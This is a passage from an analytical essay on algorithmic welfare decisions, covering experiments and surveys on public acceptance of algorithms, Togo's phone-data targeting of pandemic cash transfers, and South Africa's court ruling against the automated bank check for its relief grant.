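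Each player saw her own tokens and a partner's, and chose whether a human or an algorithm should redistribute them. If the two players disagreed, the computer picked one player's choice at random. Players did this six times with different partners and saw the results only at the end. The human was another volunteer, who received a flat 10 euros and was told to "make a fair decision".

The algorithm was much simpler than DeepMind's. The researchers asked 506 people in Britain and Germany what would be fair in each situation that could arise. The share who chose each answer became the probability that the algorithm would choose it. For example, when one player had earned 100 tokens by effort and the other none, 76 per cent of respondents left the tokens where they were and 22 per cent split them, so the algorithm did each with the same probability. Players knew that it applied the judgments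 of several hundred people, but not that it chose among those judgments at random.

To vary the risk of human bias, the researchers first asked everyone which of two paintings they preferred. The psychologist Henri Tajfel had shown in 1970 that groupings as trivial as this can lead people to discriminate. The choices stayed secret in some sessions, but in others both players and the human decider saw them, so the decider might favour a player who had made the same choice. If people valued the algorithm for its impartiality, more of them should have picked it when the choices were visible.

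Players chose the algorithm 63.3 per cent of the time when the paintings were hidden and 63.9 per cent when they were visible. Those who stood to gain from favouritism chose the algorithm about as often as those who stood to lose. Players who had earned more than their partners through effort or talent were more likely to choose the human.

It is hard to tell why the majority preferred the algorithm. They were comparing one stranger's judgment with a rule drawn from hundreds of people's, so some of them may have preferred the crowd to the individual. Chugunova and Luhan think fear of an individual's arbitrary decisions is unlikely to explain the result, because players' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. But someone can trust a crowd's sense of fairness more than a stranger's without being especially risk-averse.

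The players then rated their satisfaction with each result and its fairness on seven-point scales. They rated human decisions about a quarter of a point higher on both, even after the researchers allowed for how much each player received. Decisions that followed none of the four theories scored 0.8 points lower for satisfaction and 1.4 points lower for fairness. Such a decision might let the winner of the coin toss keep everything but make the harder worker share. The algorithm made these decisions 13 per cent of the time, against 3 per cent for the humans, because it drew lots separately for each task.

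Players tolerated a decision based on a theory they did not share, as long as it followed some theory consistently. They rated decisions lower when they lost tokens overall, by about 0.5 points for satisfaction and 0.9 for fairness. Neither having a choice of decider nor getting the one they chose affected their ratings. Unlike voting in Engel's tax experiment, choosing a decider gave them no control over where the money went.

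Chugunova and Luhan expect that a more consistent algorithm, such as DeepMind's, would overcome the lower ratings. It would avoid the penalty for unprincipled decisions, but in their analysis players rated humans a quarter of a point higher even after accounting for that penalty, so some of the gap might remain.

### Faster decisions and more wrongful refusals

Nobody in Hamburg needed the tokens to live on. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain about a more serious choice, describing AI programs that would decide benefit claims faster than officials but wrongly refuse more people.

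| Survey | Respondents | Wait with officials | Wait with the program | Extra wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, February 2022 | 987, a fifth of them claimants | 8 weeks | 1 to 6 weeks shorter | 5 to 30 per cent |
| UK, September 2022 | 1,462, about half of them claimants | 4 weeks | 0 to 3 weeks shorter | 0 to 20 per cent |
| US, December 2024 | 800, half of them claimants | 40 working days | 0 to 50 per cent shorter | 0 to 50 per cent |

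In the first two surveys, people answered on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the program). For each week saved, the Americans accepted on average 2.4 percentage points more wrongful refusals, and the British accepted 5 points more.

Suppose a thousand people like Ruth apply, all entitled to help. A program that is one week faster saves them about a thousand weeks of waiting in total but, at the American rate, wrongly refuses 24 more of them. If overturning each of those refusals takes more than about 40 weeks, the program causes more waiting than it saves. At the British rate, it wrongly refuses 50 more people, and the limit falls to about 20 weeks. Even below these limits, a few people may go without help for months while nearly everyone else gets it a week sooner.

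Percentages like these are easy to misread. If officials wrongly refuse 30 people in a hundred, "10 per cent more" could mean 33 or 40. The third survey told respondents that it meant 33, and they accepted a much smaller increase. To save a working week, they would accept less than one extra wrongful refusal in a hundred. The clearer figures may be only part of the reason, because these respondents were also choosing between two programs rather than between a program and an official.

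Claimants' answers were less favourable to the program than other people's, by 5.9 points on a hundred-point scale in the first survey and 5.7 in the second. These gaps are modest, but they ran in the same direction for all 56 combinations of speed and error. An ordinary opinion poll would barely show them, because when claimants make up a fifth of the sample, a gap of 5.9 points lowers the overall average by only 1.2.

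In the third survey, claimants gave slightly less weight to wrongful refusals than other people did, and only about half as much weight to speed, so a greater fear of wrongful refusals does not seem to explain their scepticism. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants care about other things that non-claimants fail to recognise. The British respondents as a whole also leaned slightly towards officials when the program was equally fast and accurate, with an average answer of 45.4.

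About half the people in each survey had to answer from the other group's point of view. In the first survey, non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to use the program by 6.4 points, and claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 4.8. In Britain, the researchers paid 3 pence for every guess within five points of the other group's average, up to 60 pence on top of a £1.60 fee. Non-claimants still overestimated by 4.2 points, while the claimants' error was 0.9 points, which could be due to chance. The researchers found no good evidence that non-claimants guessed better if they knew claimants, had claimed other benefits themselves or expected to claim in future.

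Selfish voters are a danger to a minority like Ruth's, but these surveys suggest that voters who want to help her may also choose badly, because they overestimate how much she wants a faster decision.

### A budget decided by an algorithm

In an earlier experiment, run in April 2019 and reported in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, Starke and Lünich gave 572 members of a German volunteer panel a short text about how the European Union divides its annual budget. In one version politicians decided, in another an AI system decided alone, and in a third the system made proposals that politicians then passed. Every version included the same pie chart of spending.

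Readers then rated statements from 1 to 5. The politicians scored 1.90 on whether citizens could take part in the decision or influence it. Compared with the politicians, the AI system alone scored about half a point lower and the joint arrangement about a quarter of a point lower. Readers also rated the AI system about a third of a point below the politicians on whether the process was fair and whether they accepted the decision, but they rated the joint arrangement as highly as the politicians alone.

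Readers also thought the AI system alone was less likely to achieve the budget's aims, scoring it 3.15 against 3.37 for the politicians, although the spending was identical. Starke and Lünich had expected the opposite, since earlier research had found that people rate the results of algorithms highly. The differences were fairly small, and the panel was not representative of the public. Still, approval by politicians seems to have made the process acceptable without making readers feel they had more say. We cannot tell from the experiment whether readers would feel the same if the politicians passed every proposal unread.

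### Why the answers differ

Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from what the algorithm was compared with. The students compared it with an anonymous volunteer who had no training or mandate, respondents to the benefit surveys with public servants, and participants in the budget experiment with politicians. People can prefer an algorithm to a stranger and an elected politician to an algorithm without contradicting themselves, because only replacing the politician reduces voters' say.

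The machines also differed. In Hamburg, the algorithm applied what hundreds of people considered fair, and the instructions did not mention mistakes. Nearly every question in the benefit surveys described a program that would wrongly refuse more claimants than officials did. Some of the opposition was therefore to a less accurate service, but not all of it, because British respondents preferred officials even when performance was equal.

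The stakes also differed. The average student left with 8.72 euros and might gain or lose from redistribution. Claimants were thinking about the kind of payment they live on. Readers of the budget text had nothing to gain or lose from their answers. None of the studies observed people whose income a program had cut.

The students chose the algorithm before they had seen what it would do, then rated its decisions slightly lower than a human's. A pollster would therefore report that people want either algorithms or humans to redistribute income, depending on whether the poll asked only who should decide or only about the decisions themselves.

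### Fair treatment and the chance to appeal

The American psychologist Tom Tyler found in his research on courts and the police that people are more willing to accept an authority's decisions, including those that go against them, when they think it has treated them fairly. In Abiri's summary of Tyler's account, acceptance depends on having a voice, neutrality, respectful treatment and explanations that people can understand.

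Some of the results above fit this account. When the Hamburg players could see everyone's choice of painting, they rated the decisions about a third of a point lower for both satisfaction and fairness. The researchers found no sign that the human deciders had favoured anyone, so the possibility of partiality alone seems to have lowered the ratings. Yet that possibility did not make the players more likely to choose the algorithm, which could not be partial.

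Tyler's account also suggests that the chance to appeal should make people more willing to accept a program. Dong and colleagues tested this in Britain by telling some respondents that claimants could appeal to a human official. These respondents believed it, but their preference between officials and the program barely changed, by an amount that could easily be due to chance. The Max Planck Society's press release on the study, *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), says the information slightly increased trust, but the published article reports no reliable effect.

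This is surprising, because a quick appeal would make the trade-off between speed and accuracy much better for claimants. In the example of a thousand applicants, it could cut the wait for the 24 people wrongly refused from most of a year to a few weeks. But respondents learned only that an appeal existed, and claimants may have had little reason to expect a quick or sympathetic one.

Who reviews a decision may matter more than the promise of a review. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) found that, of the factors they studied, only the decision-maker's profile affected how able, well-meaning and honest she seemed to people. Her perceived ability and honesty in turn influenced how fair they thought the decision was. Abiri adds that people need plain-language notice of their rights and an easy way to appeal, and that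 the reviewer should have to answer their main points. He also wants a public register of appeals that records the outcomes and any changes to the rules.

Neither the Hamburg experiment nor the benefit surveys gave people reasons for an individual decision, so their results don't show how much an explanation would help.

### What acceptance can establish

An agency has good reason to find out whether people accept its software. Claimants who expect a program to accuse them of fraud may not apply for money they are entitled to. In the British survey, the more people disliked a program, the more they expected to lose trust in a government that used it. Claimants also know more than most people about waiting for a decision and trying to correct one, so their doubts may point to real faults.

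Acceptance is much weaker evidence that the agency has the right to use the program. Most respondents to a national survey are not claimants, so the average mainly reflects how willing people are to let someone else risk a wrongful refusal. Even claimants' approval might partly reflect what they are used to. *Worse Than Human?* (2022), a law journal article on preferences between human and algorithmic decision-makers, found that people tend to stick with the default. An agency that surveyed people after installing its program could therefore take credit for acceptance that came from the program already being in place.

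The appeal did not change people's minds, but that is not a reason to reject appeals either. If an official hears Ruth's appeal and restores her 300 euros a month, the appeal has served its purpose, even if nobody thinks better of the program.

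## Emergency cash in Togo and the choice of who comes first

The claimants in those surveys imagined a program that would decide whether they got help. In Togo, a West African country of about eight million people, a real program selected who would receive emergency cash during the Covid-19 pandemic. It estimated people's poverty from satellite images and phone records, and the money went to those who appeared poorest.

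The scheme, called Novissi, began without machine learning. In April 2020, lockdowns had stopped many people from working, and the government had no register of poor households, but it had a recent voter roll that listed the homes and occupations of 3.6 million adults. Voters around the capital, Lomé, who had informal jobs such as hairdressing or taxi driving could dial a short code and receive $20 to $23 a month through their phones. Debenedetti (2021) reports in *Togo's Novissi Cash Transfer* that a small government team built the platform in ten days and paid nearly 450,000 people within a week of the launch.

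The program began using machine learning in its second phase, which was for poor people in the countryside and ran from November 2020 to August 2021. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives people cash, funded this phase and worked with the government and a group of university researchers. Women received about $15.50 a month and men about $13, for five months, according to *Mobile Phone Data Compared to Household Surveys*, a summary from J-PAL, a network of economists who study poverty.

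### From phone records to a payment

*Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022) explains how the second phase worked. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues wrote the paper and developed the method, so they were evaluating their own work.

To find the poorest places, Aiken and colleagues started with other researchers' satellite-based estimates of the relative wealth of every 2.4-kilometre square of Togo. They averaged these estimates over each canton, the smallest administrative unit, and the government limited the programme to the 100 poorest of the 397 cantons.

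To find the poorest people in those cantons, they needed survey data. In September 2020 the national statistics institute telephoned a sample of phone users and completed 8,915 usable interviews. An earlier survey had recorded household consumption item by item in visits of about three hours, which was not feasible by phone. The researchers therefore estimated each person's consumption from twelve facts about the household, such as what it owned, a method economists call a proxy means test. In the earlier survey, these facts accounted for 48 per cent of the variation in consumption.

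Togo's two phone companies supplied records of calls, texts, data use and mobile payments. The records show whom a person contacted, when, and through which mast, but not what anyone said. From them the researchers calculated roughly a thousand measures for each subscriber, including the number of contacts and the share of calls from each district. A machine-learning program then found which combinations best predicted the estimated consumption of the people in the survey, and the researchers used it to score every subscriber in the country. The correlation between the phone scores and the proxy means test was 0.41, where 1 would be perfect. It was 0.35 with location measures alone, which means that much of the program's predictive power came from where people made their calls.

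Suppose a farmer called Afi applies by dialling the code, entering her voter card number and accepting a notice about the use of her personal information. The budget sets the cut-off, and it covers about 29 per cent of the people who register. If Afi's score puts her among the poorest 29 per cent, she receives the money in her mobile account.

If it doesn't, she may hear nothing, because the confirmation text promised contact only to eligible people. The government ran a free phone line for problems with registration or payment, which could help if Afi had mistyped her voter number. Aiken and colleagues do not mention any way to appeal against a score. Afi would have struggled to argue an appeal anyway, because her score depended on a thousand details of her phone use. She could, however, have answered an existing ten-question survey about her household, and an official could have checked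 her answers with a neighbour or a village leader.

### Who made the choices

| Choice | Who made it | What they chose |
|---|---|---|
| Where to pay | Government | The 100 poorest cantons |
| Whom to put first there | Government | The poorest phone users |
| How to measure poverty | Researchers | Twelve household facts that stand in for consumption |
| How each phone habit counts | A program that the researchers trained | A score from about a thousand measures |
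| How many people to pay | GiveDirectly's funding set the limit | About 29 per cent of those who registered |
| How to deliver the money | Government, with the phone companies | Mobile payments |

The government therefore set the order of priority and left the formula to specialists, much as Stone and Mittelstadt recommend when they compare automated systems to insurance. Its choice of 100 cantons was a political compromise between reaching the poorest villages and not favouring particular regions too heavily.

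The weak point is the level of authority above the government. Debenedetti describes an emergency committee that the president set up by decree. Its eleven members were the president, the prime minister, other ministers and officials, and a presidential adviser. Novissi moved through budget and policy negotiations faster than usual. Parliament plays no part in her account of the policy process.

### How many of the poorest people missed out

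Imagine a thousand phone users in these cantons and enough money for 290 of them. The aim is to pay the 290 poorest. By Aiken and colleagues' figures, the phone scores pick out 136 of them. The other 154 miss out (exclusion errors), and 154 people who are less poor take their places (inclusion errors). The researchers compared this result with other ways of choosing, both for the rural programme and for an imagined national one:

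| Who comes first | Share of the poorest 29% who miss out, rural | Share who miss out, national |
|---|---|---|
| People with the lowest phone scores | 53% | 50% |
| People in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| People in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Farm workers | 59% | 48% |
| Informal workers, as in the first phase | 78% | 76% |
| Households with the fewest assets | 70% | 46% |
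| Households that look poorest on ten questions | No data | 40% |
| Households that look poorest on the proxy means test | Used as the yardstick | 37% |
| Winners of a lottery | 70% | 71% |

Aiken and colleagues report that phone scores reduced exclusion errors by 4 to 21 per cent compared with the geographic rules the government had considered, but increased them by 9 to 35 per cent compared with methods that need a full register of households. The 21 per cent reduction comes from the rural programme, where the exclusion error rate was 53 per cent with phone scores and 67 per cent with a geographic rule. The 4 per cent reduction comes from the national simulation, where the rates were 50 and 52 per cent. The increases of 9 and 35 per cent come from comparing the 50 per cent rate for phone scores with rates of 46 and 37 per cent for methods that need a register.

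The verdict therefore depends on what else the government could have done. In the autumn of 2020, a minister choosing between phone scores and a map had good reason to choose the phone scores, but with two years to prepare, there would have been good reason to build a register instead. Even the register's advantage is uncertain, because the researchers tested the proxy means test on the same survey they had used to build it, and such tests become less accurate as they age.

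The farm-worker rule complicates the case for phone scores. It did slightly worse than they did in the countryside but slightly better nationally, and anyone could understand it. Aiken and colleagues devised it for comparison; the government had not considered it, although the necessary data existed. In the rural programme, it would have missed 6 more of every 100 of the poorest people. But Afi would have known the rule and could have objected if the voter roll wrongly listed her as a shopkeeper.

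The choice of statistic also affects how large the improvement looks. A project summary, *GiveDirectly and Center for Effective Global Action*, describes phone scores as 42 per cent more precise than choosing by canton. Precision, the share of payments that go to the intended people, rose from 33 to 47 per cent. The same 14-point rise can also be described as a 21 per cent cut in errors.

All the rural figures also use the proxy means test as the benchmark for accuracy. A version of the test that the researchers built for rural households alone accounted for only 17 per cent of the variation in their consumption, so the phone score may have been more accurate than the test in some of the "errors". Most of the people who received money by mistake were not well off. About three quarters of the people surveyed fell below the international poverty line of $1.90 a day, so the program was mostly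 separating very poor people from slightly less poor ones.

Many of the poorest people were never ranked because they had not registered. About 40 per cent of voters in the eligible cantons tried to register, and 28 per cent of those who tried never succeeded. Among the poorest people who did register, the phone scores identified 61 per cent. If the poorest registered at the same rate as everyone else, then of every 100 of them, about 71 never completed an application, 18 qualified for money, and the ranking excluded 11, who were the only ones a better algorithm could have helped.

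### Predicting poverty and deciding whom to help

Even with a perfect ranking by consumption, the government would still have had to decide whether to pay the poorest first. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* (2022), an article by sociologists and statisticians, separates fair prediction from just allocation, which people often conflate in debates about algorithms. A program can achieve either without the other. The first step is to predict something about each person, and the prediction is fair, in the article's terms, if its errors do not fall systematically on people of a particular kind. The second step is to use the prediction to share out a benefit, and the rule for sharing it is just if it follows a principle that people can defend.

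The article discusses four such principles. Need would put Afi first if she lives on $1.10 a day. Efficiency would favour whoever gains most from the money, perhaps a trader who could reopen her stall. Desert might favour a nurse who worked through the epidemic, and equality would require a lottery. A fifth principle, compensation for loss, fits Novissi's first phase. Suppose a taxi driver called Kofi lived on $4 a day until the lockdown and now lives on $1.50. The first phase was meant for people like Kofi, and the second put Afi ahead of him. Aiken and colleagues suggest that a program could learn to find the people whose consumption had fallen furthest, but someone would first have to decide that Kofi's loss mattered more than Afi's poverty.

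The researchers made a similar judgment when they compared the methods by total welfare. In their formula, an extra dollar is worth eight times as much to someone who consumes half as much. Phone scores did best on this measure in the rural programme, but choosing any weight is a moral choice, as it was with the AI Economist.

The evidence on the fairness of the predictions is fairly reassuring. Aiken and colleagues found that phone scores did not systematically rank women, or any ethnic or religious group, as richer than they were, although accuracy varied a little between groups. *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022) reports that accuracy differed between Togo's regions. But the fairness audit covered only households with a phone number that matched the phone companies' records, so it could not detect unfairness to people without phones.

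### When there are fewer places

A priority rule can also have very different effects depending on how much money there is. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, show this mathematically for rules that serve everyone in one category before moving on to the next.

Suppose 50 people apply from each of two villages, A and B. The rule puts the neediest applicants in a first tier, 15 from village A and 5 from village B, and everyone else in a second tier. If there are too few places for everyone in a tier, a lottery decides who in that tier gets one.

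With 60 places, all 20 people in the first tier get one, and the other 80 applicants each have a one in two chance of getting one of the remaining 40. The expected number of places is 15 + 17.5 = 32.5 for village A and 5 + 22.5 = 27.5 for village B. With only 20 places, the first tier fills them all, and with 10, half of the first tier also misses out.

| Places | Chance in village A | Chance in village B | Gap | A's chance compared with B's |
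|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 65% | 55% | 10 points | 1.2 times |
| 20 | 30% | 10% | 20 points | 3 times |
| 10 | 15% | 5% | 10 points | 3 times |

The gap is 10 points with either 60 or 10 places, so an official who looked only at the gap might think nothing had changed. But with 10 places, an applicant from village B would see that people in the next village were three times as likely to get help. Moon and Guha argue that people waiting for help may judge a rule by this ratio. Their example uses figures from homeless shelters in a large North American city. If the city housed only 5 per cent of the people in its shelters and put families before single adults, refugees would have a 5.5 per cent chance of being housed and everyone else a 4.4 per cent chance, because refugees are more often in families.

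Giving each tier half of the 20 places would narrow the ratio, with chances of about 24 per cent in village A and 16 per cent in village B. But 10 of the 20 neediest people would go without, compared with none under strict priority. Better predictions can't settle which rule to use, because the example already assumes that everyone is in the right tier.

Someone who believes in helping the neediest first can reply that village A should receive more because it has more needy people. That is a good reply, and Moon and Guha do not claim that priority rules are illegitimate. But whoever cuts the budget from 60 places to 20 also changes how the rule treats the two villages, so a legislature that approved the rule for 60 places might want to reconsider it.

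### The emergency and the objections to the method

*Technology-Driven Development* (Behsudi 2022), an interview with Togo's digital minister, Cina Lawson, reports that Novissi paid $34 million to more than 920,000 people across both phases, about a quarter of all adults. It did so without crowding applicants into offices during an epidemic. Visiting households would also have been difficult. Aiken and colleagues planned a large in-person survey for early 2021, but a new wave of infections forced them to postpone it indefinitely.

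This defence is strongest for the first phase, which used the voter roll and mobile payments, not machine learning, to pay 450,000 people in a week. By the time the second phase began, the government had been running Novissi for seven months. Lazar's exception for grave and urgent threats could still apply to people who were going hungry, but ministers had had some time to consult others about who should come first.

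One objection concerns consent. The screen that Debenedetti reproduces asked applicants to share personal information for the purposes of the programme but did not mention call records. The researchers also scored every subscriber, including people who never applied. *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024), a study of rural Togo, notes that mobile-money records include the balances of both sender and recipient, so an applicant's file contains information about her relatives and customers.

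In reply, the researchers can point out that they replaced phone numbers with codes, kept the data on secure university servers and obtained informed consent from everyone in the phone survey before matching their answers to their records. They also acknowledge that outsiders can often identify some people in coded data. Consent requires a reasonable alternative, and hungry applicants would not have had one even if the screen had been clearer. The programme could still have asked for less data, because apart from drawing the survey sample, the method needed only the records of people who took part in the survey or applied for money.

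People without phones are a more serious problem. In the 2018–19 household survey, 71 per cent of rural men owned a phone but only 33 per cent of rural women did. Afi could register on a borrowed phone with her own SIM card, but the program could not score a card with no calls or texts in the months before. That was true of 27 per cent of the cards registered in November and December 2020, some of which people had probably bought to apply. The 53 per cent error rate does not include the missing people, who were probably poorer than average. Households that gave the survey no phone number consumed $1.75 per person a day, compared with $2.56 for those that did.

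Any scheme that paid through mobile accounts would have missed people without phones, whichever rule chose the recipients, so the choice of payment method also needs a defence. The voter roll excluded others. INCLUDE (2020), a research platform on development policy, pointed out during the first phase that refugees and economic migrants could not qualify because they were not citizens.

The last objection is that no legislature debated the cut-off. GiveDirectly can reply that it was giving away its donors' money and that nobody lost a payment they were already due. Afi's complaint is therefore weaker than that of Ruth, whose benefit the agency cut. Yet the charity's money went out through a government programme that used the state's voter roll, so Afi would naturally have held the government responsible. Parliament could have debated whether Afi should come before Kofi and whether people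 without phones should have another way to apply, even if it could not usefully have debated a thousand phone measures.

### After the emergency

Phone scores also become less reliable with age. When Aiken and colleagues used a model and phone records that were about 18 months out of date, precision fell by 10 to 14 per cent, which removed most of the advantage over choosing by area. A government that kept using the method would have to keep paying for new surveys.

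GiveDirectly has since turned the approach into a system called MobileAid, in which people enrol by phone after a disaster, and the partners have published the code for other governments and charities. GiveDirectly still says the method is best used to supplement conventional approaches, especially in a crisis. In Togo, the World Bank (2021) planned to make the Novissi platform central to a permanent system for responding to shocks. Devex's *Lessons from Togo on using technology to improve lives* reports that the bank has provided $100 million for a wider cash transfer programme, which the government hopes will reach 1.8 million people.

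A test in Afghanistan suggests that such a system could use phone records alongside survey answers. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of the research, reports that phone records scored 0.68 at identifying extremely poor households, on a scale where a lottery scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. A measure of assets scored 0.73, a measure of consumption 0.71, and phone records and survey answers together 0.78. A combined system would cost more than phone records alone because somebody has to interview the households, but an applicant like Afi could at least see and correct the answers on her file.

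## South Africa's relief grant and the automated bank check

Afi, in Togo, applied for money that a charity had donated, but South Africans who apply for the Social Relief of Distress grant are claiming a constitutional right. Their constitution promises "appropriate social assistance" to people who cannot support themselves and their dependants. The grant pays R370 a month, about 23 US dollars, to working-age adults with little or no income. An automated system checks each applicant's bank account for money and searches government databases for her name. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria struck down both checks and many related rules, and the government appealed.

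### From emergency payment to online test

Judge Leonard Twala (2025) recounts in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* that the grant began in May 2020 under disaster law. It paid R350 a month to unemployed adults who had no income and no other grant. People applied electronically, though the rules did not yet require it. In August 2021 the minister of social development opened the grant to unemployed people who received a grant for a child, set an income limit of R595 for appeals, and barred appellants from submitting new evidence.

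In April 2022 the minister moved the grant to the ordinary Social Assistance Act under new regulations. These no longer required applicants to be unemployed, which could have allowed more people to qualify. But they also lowered the income limit to R350, accepted only online applications, gave the result of the bank check priority over the databases, and made payment depend on the money available. Black Sash, a civil society organisation, challenged the lower limit in court. The government settled and raised it to R624, then the food poverty line, which is the official estimate of what a person needs each month to buy enough food.

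The legal scholar Mark Gaffley writes that 16 million people benefited at the start and 5.6 million in 2022. These figures may not measure the same thing, since the judgment records only that more than 16 million benefited "in the initial stages". The judgment's figures for March and April 2022 are easier to compare. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million, and applications fell just as steeply, from 15.8 million to 8.1 million. SASSA, the agency that pays South Africa's grants, approved 69 per cent of applicants in both months, so the sudden drop came from people who did not apply, whether because the lower limit ruled them out or because they could not manage the online form. Refusals later became more common. In March 2023, SASSA approved 8.3 million of 14 million applicants, or 59 per cent.

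### How the check reads a bank account

An applicant fills in an online form about how she supports herself and gives her bank details. SASSA compares her details with tax, student aid, unemployment insurance and home affairs records. Every month, it also asks her bank whether she has "insufficient means". If the month's deposits exceed R624, she gets nothing for that month.

The regulations did not define "income", and SASSA read it as any money a person received, for any reason. Daily Maverick (2026) quotes a woman who lost the grant after someone gave her R1,000 towards her mother's burial. She told the court she could no longer support her daughter or herself. If she received nothing else that year, her income averaged R83 a month, far below the limit, but the check covered only the month of the funeral. Australia's Robodebt scheme made the opposite mistake, spreading a year's income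 evenly over fortnights in which people had not earned it.

The check also counts money in an applicant's account as hers when it belongs to someone else. Suppose Lindiwe shares her account with two brothers, and each of the three earns R250 in a month from odd jobs. Deposits total R750, so SASSA refuses Lindiwe, although none of them has even half the permitted income. The applicants in the court case complained that the check counts money twice when relatives pass it between them. If Lindiwe's aunt receives R700 and sends it to her to buy food for the household, both women appear to have an income of R700. The check treats a loan, or money held for a neighbour, the same as wages.

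Small errors have large effects because the grant stops abruptly at the limit. A person with R620 in deposits receives the full R370 and has R990 to live on, while a person with R630 receives nothing.

The government databases are out of date, so someone who has lost her job may still be listed as employed. The applicants cited a 2021 report by the research unit SALDRU and a Treasury team, which found that officials were using unemployment data that was one to two years old. The report estimated that the system wrongly rejected 4.5 million of the 13 million eligible people. That estimate predates the 2022 regulations, but according to the judgment, both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable.

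### An appeal without new evidence

A refused applicant had 90 days to appeal online to a tribunal whose members the minister appointed. The regulations barred her from submitting anything she had not given SASSA with her application, and the application form had no place for extra documents. So the woman with the burial money could not have sent in the undertaker's bill, and the tribunal would have had the same information about the R1,000 as the software.

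Amandla's *Challenging exclusion*, which sets out the applicants' case, says the appeal merely repeated the bank and database checks. According to allAfrica, the applicants later told the Supreme Court of Appeal that 99 per cent of appeals failed. Most of those appellants may have been ineligible, but a tribunal that cannot look at new evidence has no good way to find out. The government conceded in the High Court that the appeal was too narrow.

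### What the High Court decided

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, which organises working-class communities, went to court in July 2023 with affidavits from 79 people. They relied on section 27 of the constitution, which gives everyone a right of access to social security and obliges the state to take reasonable measures, within its available resources, to achieve that right progressively. The state does not have to help everybody at once, but it must be able to explain why its policy is reasonable.

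Twala agreed with the government that a scheme on this scale needs safeguards against fraud and mistaken payments. He objected to safeguards that also kept out people who were entitled to the money. His orders dealt with faults of several kinds:

| Fault | Where it came from | What the court ordered |
|---|---|---|
| People without a phone or internet access could not apply | The regulations | SASSA must also accept applications at its offices |
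| Gifts and loans counted as income | SASSA's reading of an undefined word | Income means regular money from work, business or investments |
| The check ignored whose money it was and what it was for | The automated bank check | The rule authorising the check is invalid |
| Old records led to refusals | Poor record-keeping, which the system treated as fact | The rule authorising database checks is invalid |
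| Appellants could not explain a deposit | The regulations | The tribunal must accept new evidence |
| The limit and the grant lost value as prices rose | The regulations | The minister must produce a plan to raise both |
| Between 10 and 15 per cent of approved people went unpaid each month | Payment faults and missing account details | SASSA must produce a plan to fix the delays |

The court also limited "financial support", the other ground for disqualifying an applicant, to regular money that she has a legal right to receive, so occasional help from a brother does not count.

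A clerk working under the same regulations would have made several of these mistakes. She would have turned away anyone who applied in person, and on appeal she would have had to ignore the undertaker's bill. But she could have noticed that an applicant's job had ended two years earlier, or asked Lindiwe who else used the account.

The rule and the software are harder to separate in the case of the burial money. A clerk could have asked what the R1,000 was for, but under SASSA's interpretation of income, the answer would have made no difference. That interpretation also suited the software, because the check detected only that money had arrived. After the court narrowed the meaning of income, the check no longer measured income as the court defined it.

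Twala upheld two questions on the form that asked people seeking the grant about all the money they receive, including gifts, because SASSA could collect the answers and then count only what the law treats as income. The applicants in the case had suggested a similar repair for the bank check as an alternative to striking it down. They asked the court to order SASSA to report within six months on how it would correct the errors, and to disregard the check's results until then. Twala struck down the rule instead, which left SASSA with the questionnaire and people's own declarations. The repair would have addressed the government's worry about fraud better, because a bank record can show a regular salary even if it doesn't show what a single deposit was for.

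### A budget limit inside an eligibility test

The government estimated that up to 18.3 million people might qualify for the grant. Paying each of them R370 a month would cost about R81 billion a year. The budget for 2024/25 was R33.6 billion, which the applicants said was enough for about 8 million people.

R33.6 billion divided equally among 18.3 million people comes to R153 a month each. To stay within that budget, the government could have proposed a grant of R153, or a much lower income limit, and defended it in public. Instead, the regulations offered R370 to everyone with an income below R624, while the online form and the automated checks kept the number of recipients close to what the budget could pay for. Parliament voted on the total, but nobody voted on a rule that people without smartphones, or people who had buried a parent that month, should go without.

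This kind of cut is hard to challenge because SASSA tells each applicant that her own income is too high, so she has no reason to connect the refusal with the budget. If SASSA told ten million people that the money had run out, they would know whom to blame.

The regulations also set an explicit limit, under which payments would stop once the year's money ran out. The Treasury argued that the limit was harmless because the money had never run out. Twala replied that it had lasted only because the barriers kept people out, and he struck down the limit as well.

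Low take-up can then justify a smaller budget. According to the judgment, the fall in approvals led the Treasury to cut the grant's budget from R44 billion to R36 billion for 2023/24. The budget fell again the next year after SASSA had spent less than expected. In October 2026 the finance minister reduced the current year's allocation from R36.9 billion to R35.6 billion, which allAfrica's *SRD Grant Extended for Another Year, Minister Announces* also attributes to fewer beneficiaries than expected. If some of the people missing from the count were eligible, the smaller budget is partly a result of the checks.

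Leaving the income limit unchanged also saves money without a vote. The limit has been R624 since August 2022, while the food poverty line has risen to R855, according to Sowetan's *Why government is challenging ruling on ‘exclusionary’ SRD grant* (2026). A person with R700 a month cannot afford enough food but has too much income to qualify for the grant.

The government's intent is disputed. Kelle Howson, a researcher at the Institute for Economic Justice, argues in Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026) that the Treasury set the budget first, without estimating how many people were in need, and that the barriers followed. Twala also found an ulterior purpose, largely because officials kept using checks they knew to be inaccurate. That inference can be challenged, because an agency may keep a poor test if it believes the alternatives are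 worse. The Treasury said its only aim was to remove people who did not qualify. Whatever the officials intended, wrongful refusals saved money without anyone having to defend them as a spending cut.

Twala also considered which minister had the authority to make these choices. The Social Assistance Act requires the minister of social development to provide the grant with the finance minister's agreement, and the Treasury said this gave it a veto over the regulations. Twala held that the agreement concerns only money, and that the finance minister may therefore refuse funds but not dictate rules that reduce the number of successful applicants.

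### The government's defence

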